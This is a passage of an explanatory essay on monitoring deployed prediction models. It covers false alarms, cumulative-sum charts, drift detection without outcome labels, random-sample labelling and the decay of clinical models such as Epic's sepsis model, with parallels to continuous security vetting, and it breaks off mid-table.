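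If a monitor runs 50 independent tests a day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on a day when nothing has changed is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50). Over a year, that means about 180 false alarms spread across about 144 days. If the model deteriorates twice a year and the monitor catches it both times, only about 1 alarm in 90 is correct.

Real measurements are correlated. For example, older patients tend to take more drugs, so a day with unusual patient ages is often a day with unusual prescriptions too. This correlation concentrates the false alarms on fewer days, but the expected number is still one every two days.

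A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. If the hospital will accept a false alarm on 1 percent of days overall, it can run each of the 50 tests at 0.02 percent. This makes each test less sensitive. Suppose a real change moves one measurement by three standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of its day-to-day variation. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a test at the 1 percent level has a 75 percent chance of detecting this change on a given day. At the 0.02 percent level, the chance is 29 percent. Adding measurements that nobody expects to be useful therefore makes it harder to notice a change in the important ones. A hospital would do better to choose a few measurements for which a change would affect what it does.

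### Cumulative-sum charts

A daily test uses only the latest figure, so it can miss a small but lasting deterioration amid ordinary variation. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable.

Suppose a model's error rate averages 10 percent, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the hospital wants to know if the average rises to 12 percent. Each day it subtracts 11, the halfway point, from the error rate and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total would go negative. Over five days, error rates of 12, 13, 10, 14 and 12 percent give totals of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 6, so the total climbs even though no single day is very unusual.

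In symbols, the total on day t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

where x(t) is that day's error rate and k is the halfway point. The chart raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit, h. As long as the true error rate is 10 percent, the total tends to drift back to zero. At 12 percent it gains about a point a day, so it passes a limit of 10 after about ten days.

The choice of h trades off the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed against the average delay before the chart detects a real change. Statisticians call both of these average run lengths. The values below are standard approximations that assume the daily figures are independent and normally distributed.

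| Limit h (percentage points) | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting a rise to 12 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 120 days | 6 days |
| 8 | About 340 days | 8 days |
| 10 | About 930 days | 10 days |

Each step adds two days of delay but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. A daily threshold is much slower to detect the same rise, taking about 52 days if the hospital set it to give a false alarm every 930 days on average. It is better at catching sudden failures. If the error rate jumped to 18 percent overnight, the daily threshold would usually raise an alarm on the first day, whereas the chart with a limit of 10 would need about two days. Many monitoring schemes therefore use both and accept some extra false alarms.

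Running 50 independent charts again creates a multiple-testing problem. If each gives a false alarm every 930 days on average, the hospital gets one about every 19 days. To cut this to one a year, it would have to raise the limit on each chart to about 16, which would increase the average detection delay from 10 to 16 days.

A chart that averages 930 days to a false alarm still has about a 10 percent chance of one in its first three months. The table's averages are also calculated for independent days, but hospital data from neighboring days are similar during an influenza season. This makes runs of high values more common, so false alarms come sooner than the table's averages. The hospital should check its limit against a year or two of its own past data before relying on it.

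Several small debts may together show growing financial trouble even if each falls below the reporting threshold. An alert rule for cleared personnel could detect this by adding the debts up instead of checking each one separately. A murder warrant is serious enough to trigger an alert on its own.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much it costs to review them and how much harm is prevented by reviewing the 8 real ones. Let C be the cost of reviewing an alert and B the harm that a review prevents if the problem is real. A review is worthwhile if the probability that the problem is real exceeds C / B.

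A high share of false alarms is not enough to show that an alert threshold is wrong, because the value of a review also depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $500 and prevents $1 million of harm when it finds a serious case. Reviews then break even if 1 alert in 2,000 is right. If 1 in 126 is right, the agency spends $504,000 on 1,008 reviews and prevents $8 million of harm. If a serious case did only $50,000 of harm, the same reviews would prevent $400,000 of harm, which is less than they cost.

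Averages can also make a bad threshold look good. Suppose the agency lowers its threshold, which raises sensitivity from 80 to 90 percent and the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent. It now spends about $1.5 million in total to prevent $9 million of harm, which still looks excellent. But the change caught only one more serious case and added 2,000 false alarms, at a cost of $1 million, so it only just broke even. The agency should stop lowering the threshold when the next alert would be barely worth reviewing.

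The harm an alert prevents depends partly on how much sooner it reveals the problem. The council reports DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting identifies problem behavior an average of three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These gains look larger than the old schedules would allow. If reinvestigations took place on time every five or ten years, problem behavior would go undetected for an average of two and a half or five years, and even instant detection could not save more than that on average. Overdue reinvestigations might account for the difference.

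An extra alert also does more harm when reviewers are already busy, because it delays every case behind it, including serious ones. Staff who find nothing in 125 out of 126 alerts may start to skim them, as doctors and nurses can with sepsis alerts. Lowering the threshold can therefore cause staff to catch fewer serious cases.

Missed problems and false alarms may not affect the party that sets the threshold equally. A security agency takes the blame for a missed spy, while much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the employee whose transfer is on hold, so the agency has reason to set its threshold low. A company that sells a medical model has reason to set its threshold high, because it loses business when an alarm takes the model out of use, while patients suffer when a fault raises no alarm. This is a reason to let the certifying authority set the threshold, or at least approve it,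 before the model goes into service.

### Whether triage solves the problem

Defenders of continuous vetting could reply that most alerts never get a lengthy review. The Department of Homeland Security classifies only 2 percent of its alerts as high risk, and if staff or software can dismiss the rest quickly, a large number of alerts does little harm.

Triage is clearly better than giving every alert the same attention. Suppose that a $50 first look at the 1,008 alerts sends 90 percent of the serious cases and 5 percent of the others to a $500 review. About 57 alerts would get that review, and 1 in 8 of them would be serious. The total cost would be about $79,000, compared with $504,000 for reviewing every alert in full.

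But the first look is another threshold, so it also misses some serious cases. The checks flag 80 percent of serious cases and the first look passes on 90 percent of those, so the agency now catches 72 percent, or about 7 of the 10 serious cases instead of 8. The calculation also assumes that the first look adds information. A clerk who only rereads the record that set off the alert will often repeat the software's mistake.

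Triage has not prevented backlogs either. The pending alert inquiries that tripled in a single quarter were the cases left after DCSA's first sorting. Czyz argues that agencies need more modern tools to process the growing volume. Faster initial sorting would help, but investigators would still have to handle the remaining cases.

The hardest errors to find are serious cases rated low-risk, because staff close those alerts without a full inquiry. A random sample can show how common such errors are, but only if it is large. If an agency fully investigated 1,000 of 460,000 low-risk alerts and found nothing serious, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 were serious. That would still allow for almost 1,400 serious cases. To lower that limit to 46, the agency would have to investigate about 30,000 alerts and find nothing serious.

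A hospital has an easier task with its models. With about 180 false alarms a year, it could fully investigate a random fifth of the alarms its staff had dismissed, or around three a month. After a few years, it would have a usable estimate of how often staff were wrong to dismiss an alarm.

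## What drift detection can see without knowing the outcomes

Better thresholds and faster triage help only with problems that produce a signal. A model can lose accuracy while everything its monitor measures stays the same, because most monitors receive no data on whether the predictions were right.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

Input monitoring compares the cases a model now receives with a reference set, such as its test set. Output monitoring does the same with the model's predictions or its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Only error monitoring measures accuracy directly, because it compares the predictions with the true outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels.

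| Kind of monitoring | Data needed | Usual wait for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The inputs alone | Minutes to hours |
| Outputs | The model's predictions or confidence | Minutes to hours |
| Errors | Predictions and labels | Days to years |

Solozobov (2026) gives the waits for inputs and outputs in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a preprint on models that assess fraud, credit and medical risk. The wait for labels depends on the outcome. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender learns of a default only months after making the loan, and that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge. Some medical outcomes take years.

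A delay in the labels delays detection by the same amount. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested a label-based monitor on simulated data in which the relation between input and outcome changed. It detected the change after 1,300 cases when labels arrived promptly, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The delays did not slow the monitor's detection of changes in the inputs, which requires no labels.

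Even labels that arrive promptly take time to accumulate. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, an error-based detector found 92 percent of the changes but needed 12 days to tell them from normal variation. Statistical tests took 6 days but raised more false alarms.

Using only the labels that arrive early is risky, because frauds that customers report within days may differ from those that take months to discover. Solozobov also describes indirect signs of error, such as how often staff override the model or customers complain. These appear within days or weeks, but a new policy or a staff shortage can produce them too. Another option is to run a second model on the same cases and count disagreements, but this fails if the change causes both models to make the same errors.

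### A two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same population. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which examines one measurement at a time. To compare patients' ages, the hospital calculates for every age z the share of reference patients who are that age or younger, F_ref(z), and the same share for recent patients, F_new(z). The test statistic is the widest gap between the two:

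D = max |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

For example, 50 percent of 1,000 reference patients may be 60 or younger, while only 42 percent of 1,000 recent patients are. If no other age cutoff gives a wider gap, D is 8 percentage points. Two samples of this size from the same population would differ by more than 6.1 points only 5 percent of the time, so the test signals a shift. If the hospital tests 50 measurements and divides the 5 percent among them, the threshold rises to 8.7 points, and the 8-point gap in ages no longer counts as a shift.

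The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If a test finds no drift and a hospital takes this as evidence that its model still works, the hospital is making the much stronger assumption that any harmful change would alter the measurements it tests. Testing each measurement separately also misses changes in how the measurements relate to each other. For example, the distributions of ages and drug doses can each stay the same while the larger doses move from younger patients to older ones.

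More data makes the test more sensitive but doesn't make its alarms more important. With 10,000 patients in each group, the limit for a single test falls to 1.9 points, and with a million it falls to 0.2. At that size, almost any difference between this year's patients and last year's will count as a shift.

Pictures contain thousands of measurements, so Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of condensing the data before testing for shifts. Testing the classifier's own outputs worked best. It detected 47 percent of the simulated shifts in two collections of small pictures when given 100 new pictures, 70 percent with 1,000 and 79 percent with 10,000.

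### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A hospital would rather know the model's current accuracy than whether its inputs have changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a way to estimate it without new labels:

1. Run the model on labeled reference cases and count its errors, for instance 50 in 1,000.
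2. Rank those cases by the model's confidence and choose the threshold that leaves exactly 50 of them below it. Here it might be 0.70.
3. Run the model on new cases without labels and count how many fall below 0.70. If 80 in 1,000 do, the estimated error rate is 8 percent and the estimated accuracy 92 percent.

The 50 cases below the threshold don't have to be the 50 errors. The method requires only that the two counts match, and it assumes they will still match in the new data. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and language datasets. Many of the shifts in these tests, such as corrupted pictures, can reduce a model's confidence along with its accuracy.

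Confidence can also stay high while accuracy falls. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed a model trained on January data from the messaging service Telegram. By May its error rate had risen from 13.4 to 34.6 percent, but its average uncertainty had risen only from 0.212 to 0.242. Between March and May, uncertainty fell slightly while the error rate kept rising. On Reddit data from 2019 to 2023, ranking the years by uncertainty gave almost the right order, but uncertainty rose by only about a tenth while the error rate more than doubled. The paper's monitor averages uncertainty instead of counting cases below a threshold, but it relies on the same link between confidence and error.

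Other estimators depend on assumptions about the cause of the shift. Leest and colleagues tested two of them on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The first reweights old labeled cases to match the new mix of customers, so it assumes the customers have changed. The second assumes the customers are the same and only the recorded data have changed. They measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departures the model catches with the share of its predicted departures that are correct.

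| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of the first estimator | Error of the second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| More customers with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data fault that set half of the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well when its assumption held, but when the assumption failed, the estimate was worse than supposing the model was as good as before.

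### A fall in accuracy that leaves the inputs unchanged

The main gap in these methods, which no refinement can remove, is that they cannot detect a change in outcomes when the model's inputs and predictions stay the same. Suppose a hospital's model predicts from symptoms and blood tests whether a standard antibiotic will cure an infection, and is right in 95 percent of cases. Then the bacteria behind 5 percent of the cases become resistant. These patients have the same symptoms and blood results as before, so the model still predicts a cure, but the drug no longer works. If the model used to be right about all of them, its accuracy falls to 90 percent.

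A two-sample test now compares two groups from the same distribution, so it raises an alarm only as often as it would by chance, whether the hospital tests 100 patients or 10 million. Monitoring the outputs is no better. The model calculates its predictions and confidence from the inputs, so these also keep their old distribution, and the confidence method would still estimate an accuracy of 95 percent.

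The reason is clear from the definition of accuracy. If f(x) is the model's prediction for input x, then

Accuracy = sum over all x of P(x) × P(Y = f(x) | x)

Unlabeled data provide information about the first factor, P(x), but the resistant bacteria changed only the second. The loss of accuracy depends on which cases change. If there are two possible outcomes, the model was 95 percent accurate, and the right answer flips for a typical 5 percent of cases, then 4.75 percent of all predictions become wrong and 0.25 percent become right, so accuracy falls by 4.5 points.

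Garg and colleagues prove more generally that old labeled data and new inputs determine a model's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one relation between input and outcome. The same visible shift can therefore be consistent with different accuracies. For example, a crude model might label every patient with a fever as infected and everyone else as healthy. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are infected, and 90 of those have a fever, as do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The model makes 100 errors, so its accuracy is 90 percent. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 18 to 34 percent. Two explanations fit the same temperature records. If a fever is still as likely as before to mean infection, accuracy has fallen to 82 percent. If infection has become three times as common and causes fever as often as before, accuracy is still 90 percent.

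Solozobov tested the gap on a public dataset of 590,540 online purchases by altering the later data in known ways. A combination of input, output and confidence monitors detected a shift in every period with altered inputs, but never detected the change that left the inputs alone. That failure follows almost by definition, but the situation is realistic because fraudsters try to make their purchases look like everyone else's.

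Record checks on cleared personnel have the same gap, since they cover only conduct that leaves a record. An employee who starts copying secret files for a foreign government, but takes no traceable payment and makes no suspicious trips, has the same credit, criminal and travel records as before. Searching those records hourly instead of weekly would not reveal the copying. An agency would need a source that records the conduct itself, such as logs of who opened which files. Unlike bacteria, a spy who knows which records the government checks can also avoid leaving any.

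### Large shifts that do no harm

A test can also detect drift that does not reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used a collection of photographs that show 100 objects from every side. The reference photographs covered one half of the rotation and the new photographs covered the other half. The test clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new photographs.

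One explanation, from *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025), is that the new cases may lie far from the model's decision boundary, on the correct side. If a lender's model approves applicants who earn more than $50,000, and typical applicants' incomes rise from $80,000 to $120,000, every test for input drift will raise an alarm. The model's decisions may well be as good or better, because fewer applicants are borderline.

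The alarm doesn't distinguish between these situations. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, describes an online shop whose logs show a sudden drop in visits by younger customers. The shop can ignore the drop if it comes from an advertising campaign for older shoppers. It should retrain its model if a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, and repair the logs if a software change has corrupted them. Engineers need information from outside the model to tell which has happened.

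### How often alarms coincide with lost accuracy

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, trained a model on hospital admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. The data shifted, but the model lost little or no accuracy, so nearly any alarm would have been false. The researchers' own monitor, which measures how much slightly different versions of a model disagree, raised fewer alarms than competing methods. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods raised alarms.

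They also ran eight detectors on three datasets where models were known to lose accuracy. The table gives the share of runs in which a detector raised an alarm after 50 new cases.

| Dataset | Weakest detector | Strongest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 27% | 98% |
| A second version of a standard picture test | 4% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 23% | 99% |

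The detectors were set to allow false alarms in 10 percent of runs. On the second picture test, four of the eight detectors raised alarms in only 4 or 5 percent of runs, so they did no better than chance at finding a real loss. No detector was best on all three datasets.

Oda's experiment separates the two kinds of error more clearly. Oda simulated ten runs for each kind of change, each with 20,000 cases and the change halfway through. The input-only detector caught the harmless input shift but missed every change in the relation between input and outcome, so none of its alarms coincided with lost accuracy. Detectors that track errors found many of the harmful changes, but they also raised alarms about the harmless shift. Retraining after that shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. Oda's own monitor uses labels to tell the two kinds of change apart and made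 no mistakes in 40 runs. However, this is a short preprint by one author, and Oda calculates that 40 runs without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 9 percent.

Accuracy can also stay stable in ordinary data. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found no statistically significant loss of performance in four later periods of fraud data, each with 59,054 records. Some alarms occur without any shift. In a test on unchanged data in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), one popular measure raised an alarm on nearly all of 30 days when it had only 50 or 100 records a day.

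These results show that input alarms are a poor guide to accuracy, but they don't give a rate that a hospital could apply to its own model. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose the shifts and therefore how many were harmful. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) also reports that existing benchmarks have no consistent rule for matching alarms to changes or counting repeated alarms. A detector that raises five alarms after one change might get credit for one detection in one study and a penalty for four false alarms in another.

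### Labeling a random sample

The remedy is to find out the right answer for some cases. A hospital can have specialists read a random sample of the retinal photographs its model has graded, or have a laboratory test the bacteria from a random sample of patients. Because the hospital does this whether or not an alarm has gone off, it can detect a loss of accuracy even when the inputs haven't changed.

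The number of labels depends on how small a loss the hospital wants to detect. An accuracy p measured on n labels has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), a standard formula that *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for evaluating monitors, also uses. To tell a normal accuracy p₀ from a reduced accuracy p₁, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, the hospital needs about

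n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 percent, this gives about 820 labels. The hospital would expect 41 errors among them if accuracy had not changed and 57 if it had fallen, and would raise an alarm at 52. The table also shows the number of labels needed for a 90 percent chance of detection.

| Fall in accuracy | Labels for an 80 percent chance | Labels for a 90 percent chance |
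|---|---|---|
| 95 to 90 percent | 150 | 220 |
| 95 to 93 percent | 820 | 1,170 |
| 95 to 94 percent | 3,100 | 4,400 |

The resistant bacteria would probably show up in 150 laboratory tests, though no amount of input data could reveal them. Detecting the smaller fall, to 93 percent, takes 820 labels a quarter, or about nine cases a day. If each case takes a specialist two minutes, that is 27 hours of work a quarter. There would be one false alarm every five years on average. Halving the loss the hospital wants to detect roughly quadruples the work.

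These figures treat the original 95 percent as exact. If it also came from a limited test set, the hospital would need about 1,740 labels in each of the two samples to detect a fall to 93 percent. The new labels must also be as good as the original ones, so the same kind of reviewer should label both samples. If specialists mislabel 3 percent of cases at random, a model that is still 95 percent accurate will appear to be only 92.3 percent accurate.

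Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the new cases that look least like the reference data, and found that they could approximate the model's accuracy by labeling only a hundredth or a thousandth of the inputs. But this works only if the harm occurs in cases whose inputs have changed. The hospital would still need a random sample to catch a change like the resistant bacteria.

Sampling also doesn't help when the outcome hasn't happened yet. A specialist can check a photograph for eye disease today, but nobody can yet know whether a new borrower will default in two years. The latest accuracy figure for a model that predicts such outcomes always describes decisions made some time ago. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, unless it approves a few of them at random.

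Agencies could do the equivalent for cleared personnel by fully investigating a random sample of people whose record checks have found nothing. The few remaining national security reinvestigations can't serve as that sample, because most follow up issues the checks have already raised. But agencies would learn less from a random sample than a hospital does. If 10 people in 100,000 have a serious problem, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 820 has a 92 percent chance of including none of them.

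## How clinical prediction models decay after deployment

Hospitals eventually learn what happened to most of their patients, so researchers can compare many years of predictions with the outcomes. These comparisons are therefore the main evidence on performance decay, a fall in a model's measured accuracy or calibration over time.

### Kidney-injury models in veterans' hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops during a hospital stay. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict it from the records of patients admitted to Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2003. The methods included regression, which adds up weighted risk factors; random forests, which combine many decision trees; and neural networks. The researchers then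 tested each model on admissions from the next nine years.

All seven models kept their discrimination, but their calibration got worse because they increasingly overpredicted the risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that discrimination stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. If nothing else had changed, that fall would have multiplied every patient's odds by about 0.79, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent would have had an actual risk of 16.5 percent. Patients' ranking by risk would have stayed the same, so a hospital that tracked only discrimination would not have detected the overprediction during the nine years.

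Later patients were also older, more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, and they took more drugs. Davis and colleagues found that the growing overprediction closely tracked the falling injury rate, while the differences between methods coincided with changes in how risk factors related to the outcome.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, decayed in the same direction. Van Calster and colleagues cite data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 percent and 2.8 percent died, so it had gone from overestimating mortality by a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7. Predicted risk rose because patients had more of the risk factors that the model counts, but a smaller share died, presumably because care had improved.

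It is less clear which kinds of model decay fastest. In the kidney study, overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with seven models that predict death within 30 days. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both sets of models, reports that one type of regression held up about as well as the random forest in the mortality study.

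The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1, the ideal value, in later periods. The tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their high predictions were too high and their low ones too low. A certifying authority therefore has no good reason to exempt one type of model from checks, and Davis concludes that hospitals should routinely reassess all of them.

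### A sepsis model that was poor from the start

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

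The Epic Sepsis Model's discrimination was 0.63, not far above guessing. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it raised alerts on 18 percent of patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. In 1,000 hospitalizations, it would flag about 180 patients, including 23 of the 70 with sepsis. Only 7 percent of all patients with sepsis were flagged by the model after clinicians had missed them, so it added little to the clinicians' own judgment.

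These results are bad, but they are not evidence of decay. The test covered December 2018 to October 2019, soon after the model's release. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's better figures were not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, and this mismatch already existed when the hospital switched the model on.

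Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's discrimination in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

A hospital can tell whether a model has worsened or was always poor only if it measured the model at installation. Suppose discrimination is 0.63 in the third year. If it was 0.80 in the first month, something has changed, and the hospital should find out what. If it was already 0.63, the hospital should never have certified the model. Continuous vetting starts from a completed investigation, so an agency knows which concerns already existed when it enrolled someone. Hospitals often skip the equivalent step. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*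 that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them locally.

### What Covid-19 did to the alerts

The pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic model's alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
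|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Part of the rise came from the hospitals canceling elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14 percent. The rest must have come from sicker patients, Covid-19 cases that resembled sepsis, or both.

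The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts don't prove that the model had become worse. Even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and Covid-19 is viral. In certification terms, the model's purpose was the same, but the conditions for its use no longer held.

Nurses were the first to notice the problem and reported that there were too many alerts, so the University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalization. Counting alerts per patient would have shown the increase without any data on outcomes.

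In a simulation using an Australian hospital's data, the damage was slower and lasted longer. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, tested a model that predicts at triage whether a child will need a bed. They used 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital, reserving the first year of data for training. Drift increased from January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest wave of Covid-19. A version they never updated missed the daily number of admissions by an average of 2.7 beds in 2019 and 10.6 in the first half of 2024, when the hospital admitted just under 40 children a day. Its discrimination fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.80. Switching the model off during the wave and back on afterwards would not have solved the problem, because the error was still large two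 years later.

The Perth model predicted too few admissions, while the VA models predicted too many kidney injuries. A hospital therefore can't assume that old models err on the side of caution.

### When a correct warning looks like an error

The VA and Perth studies ran their models on past records, so the predictions could not have influenced anyone's treatment. A model in use is harder to judge, because staff who see its warnings try to prevent what it predicts.

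Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40 percent risk of sepsis, so 40 of them would develop it without extra care. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases. The records now show 20 cases where the model predicted 40, so an error monitor will show the model overestimating risk by a factor of two.

If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will give similar patients a risk of 20 percent. With an alert threshold of 30 percent, these patients no longer set off an alert, so staff stop treating them early and 40 in 100 develop sepsis again. The retraining makes the model worse because its original predictions were accurate.

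In general, if r is the risk without a warning, t the share of patients who receive extra treatment because of the warning, and e the share of cases that this treatment prevents, then

Observed rate = r × (1 − t × e)

With r at 40 percent, t at 1 and e at one-half, the observed rate is 20 percent. It would also be 20 percent if the untreated risk had fallen to 20 percent and the treatment were useless. Outcome records alone cannot distinguish these two explanations, and a response that suits one would be wrong for the other.

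Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a standard definition of sepsis that counts a patient as possibly infected only if a clinician has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so cause the patient to meet part of the definition. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals adopted the newer model, but this is only mildly reassuring because the older model had been prompting staff in the same way for years.

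The cleanest solution is to run a model silently before launch, without showing anyone its predictions, which gives the hospital a baseline free of feedback. After launch, it is usually too late to do this. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that testing both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care. A hospital could still withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, though this is hard to defend if the alerts save lives. Or it could record which treatments followed a warning and estimate their effect from clinical trials.

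Personnel vetting has a similar problem. If an alert about debts leads a security manager to arrange help, and the employee never becomes a risk, the case looks like a false alarm in the statistics. An agency that tightened its alert rules to eliminate such cases would lose some of its most useful alerts.

### Recalibrating, refitting or replacing

A hospital that has confirmed a real decline can correct the model's output, re-estimate its internal weights or switch to another model. The lightest correction works on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model assigns to a patient:

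New log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing only a, the intercept, multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Changing b, the slope, brings predictions closer together or spreads them further apart. *Learning from drops* (2026), a review of cancer models based on blood tests, recommends matching the response to the fault. The first three rows below are based on that advice.

| Response | Suitable fault | Main drawback |
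|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the intercept | Patients in the right order, average risk too high or low | Cannot improve the ranking |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | As above, with predictions too extreme or too timid | Cannot improve the ranking |
| Refit the weights | Risk factors now relate differently to the outcome | Needs many recorded outcomes |
| Replace the model | Wrong inputs, wrong definition of the outcome or poor results from the start | Needs new evidence for certification |

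More extensive model updates are not always better. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), another review, concludes that if discrimination is good, simple recalibration can often improve calibration about as much as a more complex revision. Refitting can even make a model worse when the outcome is rare, because the number of recorded events matters more than the number of patients. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) refitted a screening score on 250 new responses from each of four later surveys, and each time its discrimination was about 0.04 lower than if the score had been left alone. The samples typically contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, too few to estimate the weights well.

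Even the lightest correction changes a model's behavior. If a hospital multiplied the odds from one of the VA models by 0.79 and kept an alert threshold of 20 percent, patients with an original risk between 20 and 24 percent would no longer trigger an alert. The model would still rank patients in the same order, but its sensitivity and false-alarm rate would both fall, so the figures in its certificate would be out of date.

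Epic's second sepsis model is an example of replacement. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that Epic released it in November 2022 and that each site trains it on local data, whereas the first version had fixed weights. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new model did better at every site.

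The new model still needs local checks. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Replacement has been slow. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new model, according to Epic, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one. A hospital has no particular occasion to reconsider a model if its approval has no end date.

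### Fixed schedules and triggered updates

In their 2017 kidney study, Davis and colleagues recommended that hospitals update models when performance drops quickly, not only once or twice a year. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a detector that members of the same group built for this purpose. It compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive, alerts the hospital's technical staff when the two diverge, and identifies recent data suitable for an update.

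*Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared triggered and scheduled updates of a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart. The researchers followed the model through 90,295 VA procedures between 2013 and 2019 and divided the number of injuries by the number each version predicted, so a ratio of 1 means the two numbers match.

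| Strategy | Updates | Observed injuries / predicted injuries |
|---|---|---|
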